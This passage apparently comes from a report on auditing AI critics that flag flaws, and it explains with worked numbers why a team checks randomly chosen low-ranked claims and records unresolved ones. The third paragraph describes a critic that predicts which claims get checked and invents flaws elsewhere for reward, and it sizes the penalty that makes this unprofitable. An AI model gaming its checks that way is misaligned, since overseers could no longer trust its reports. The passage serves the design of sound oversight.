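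These calculations use the table's counts of real flaws, which the team does not know. Suppose the team checks ten high-ranked claims and finds that six are real. That result fits the table, but it fits equally well if 60% of all the claims are real and the signal is useless. The 80 lower-ranked claims contain 18 real flaws in the first case and 48 in the second. Checking more high-ranked claims could not distinguish the two cases.

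The team could instead check seven high-ranked claims and three chosen at random from the other 80. If the table is right, this would find 4.9 real flaws on average instead of six, but the team would learn something about claims it would otherwise never examine. At least one of the three random checks would find a real flaw 54% of the time if the table is right and 94% of the time if the signal is useless, so one round often wouldn't show which is true. Over ten similar rounds, the team would expect about seven real flaws among the 30 randomly chosen claims if the table is right and 18 if the signal is useless. Continuing the random checks would also help the team notice if the signal stopped working.

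Random selection matters because people would otherwise tend to pick claims that look suspicious or are easy to check, and these may not resemble the rest. It also matters if the results affect the critics' training, because a critic that could predict which claims the team would check could gain by inventing flaws elsewhere. With three checks among 80 claims, each claim has a 3.75% chance of selection. If an invented flaw earned one point when nobody checked it, the penalty for an exposed one would have to be about 26 points for inventing flaws to lose points on average.

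The team may be unable to settle some of the randomly chosen claims, as with the one about step 212. It should record these as unresolved and not replace them with easier ones, because the results would then appear to describe all the claims while describing only the checkable ones. If six of 30 random checks ended without an answer, the team would know that roughly a fifth of its lower-ranked claims were of a kind it had never tested the signal on.
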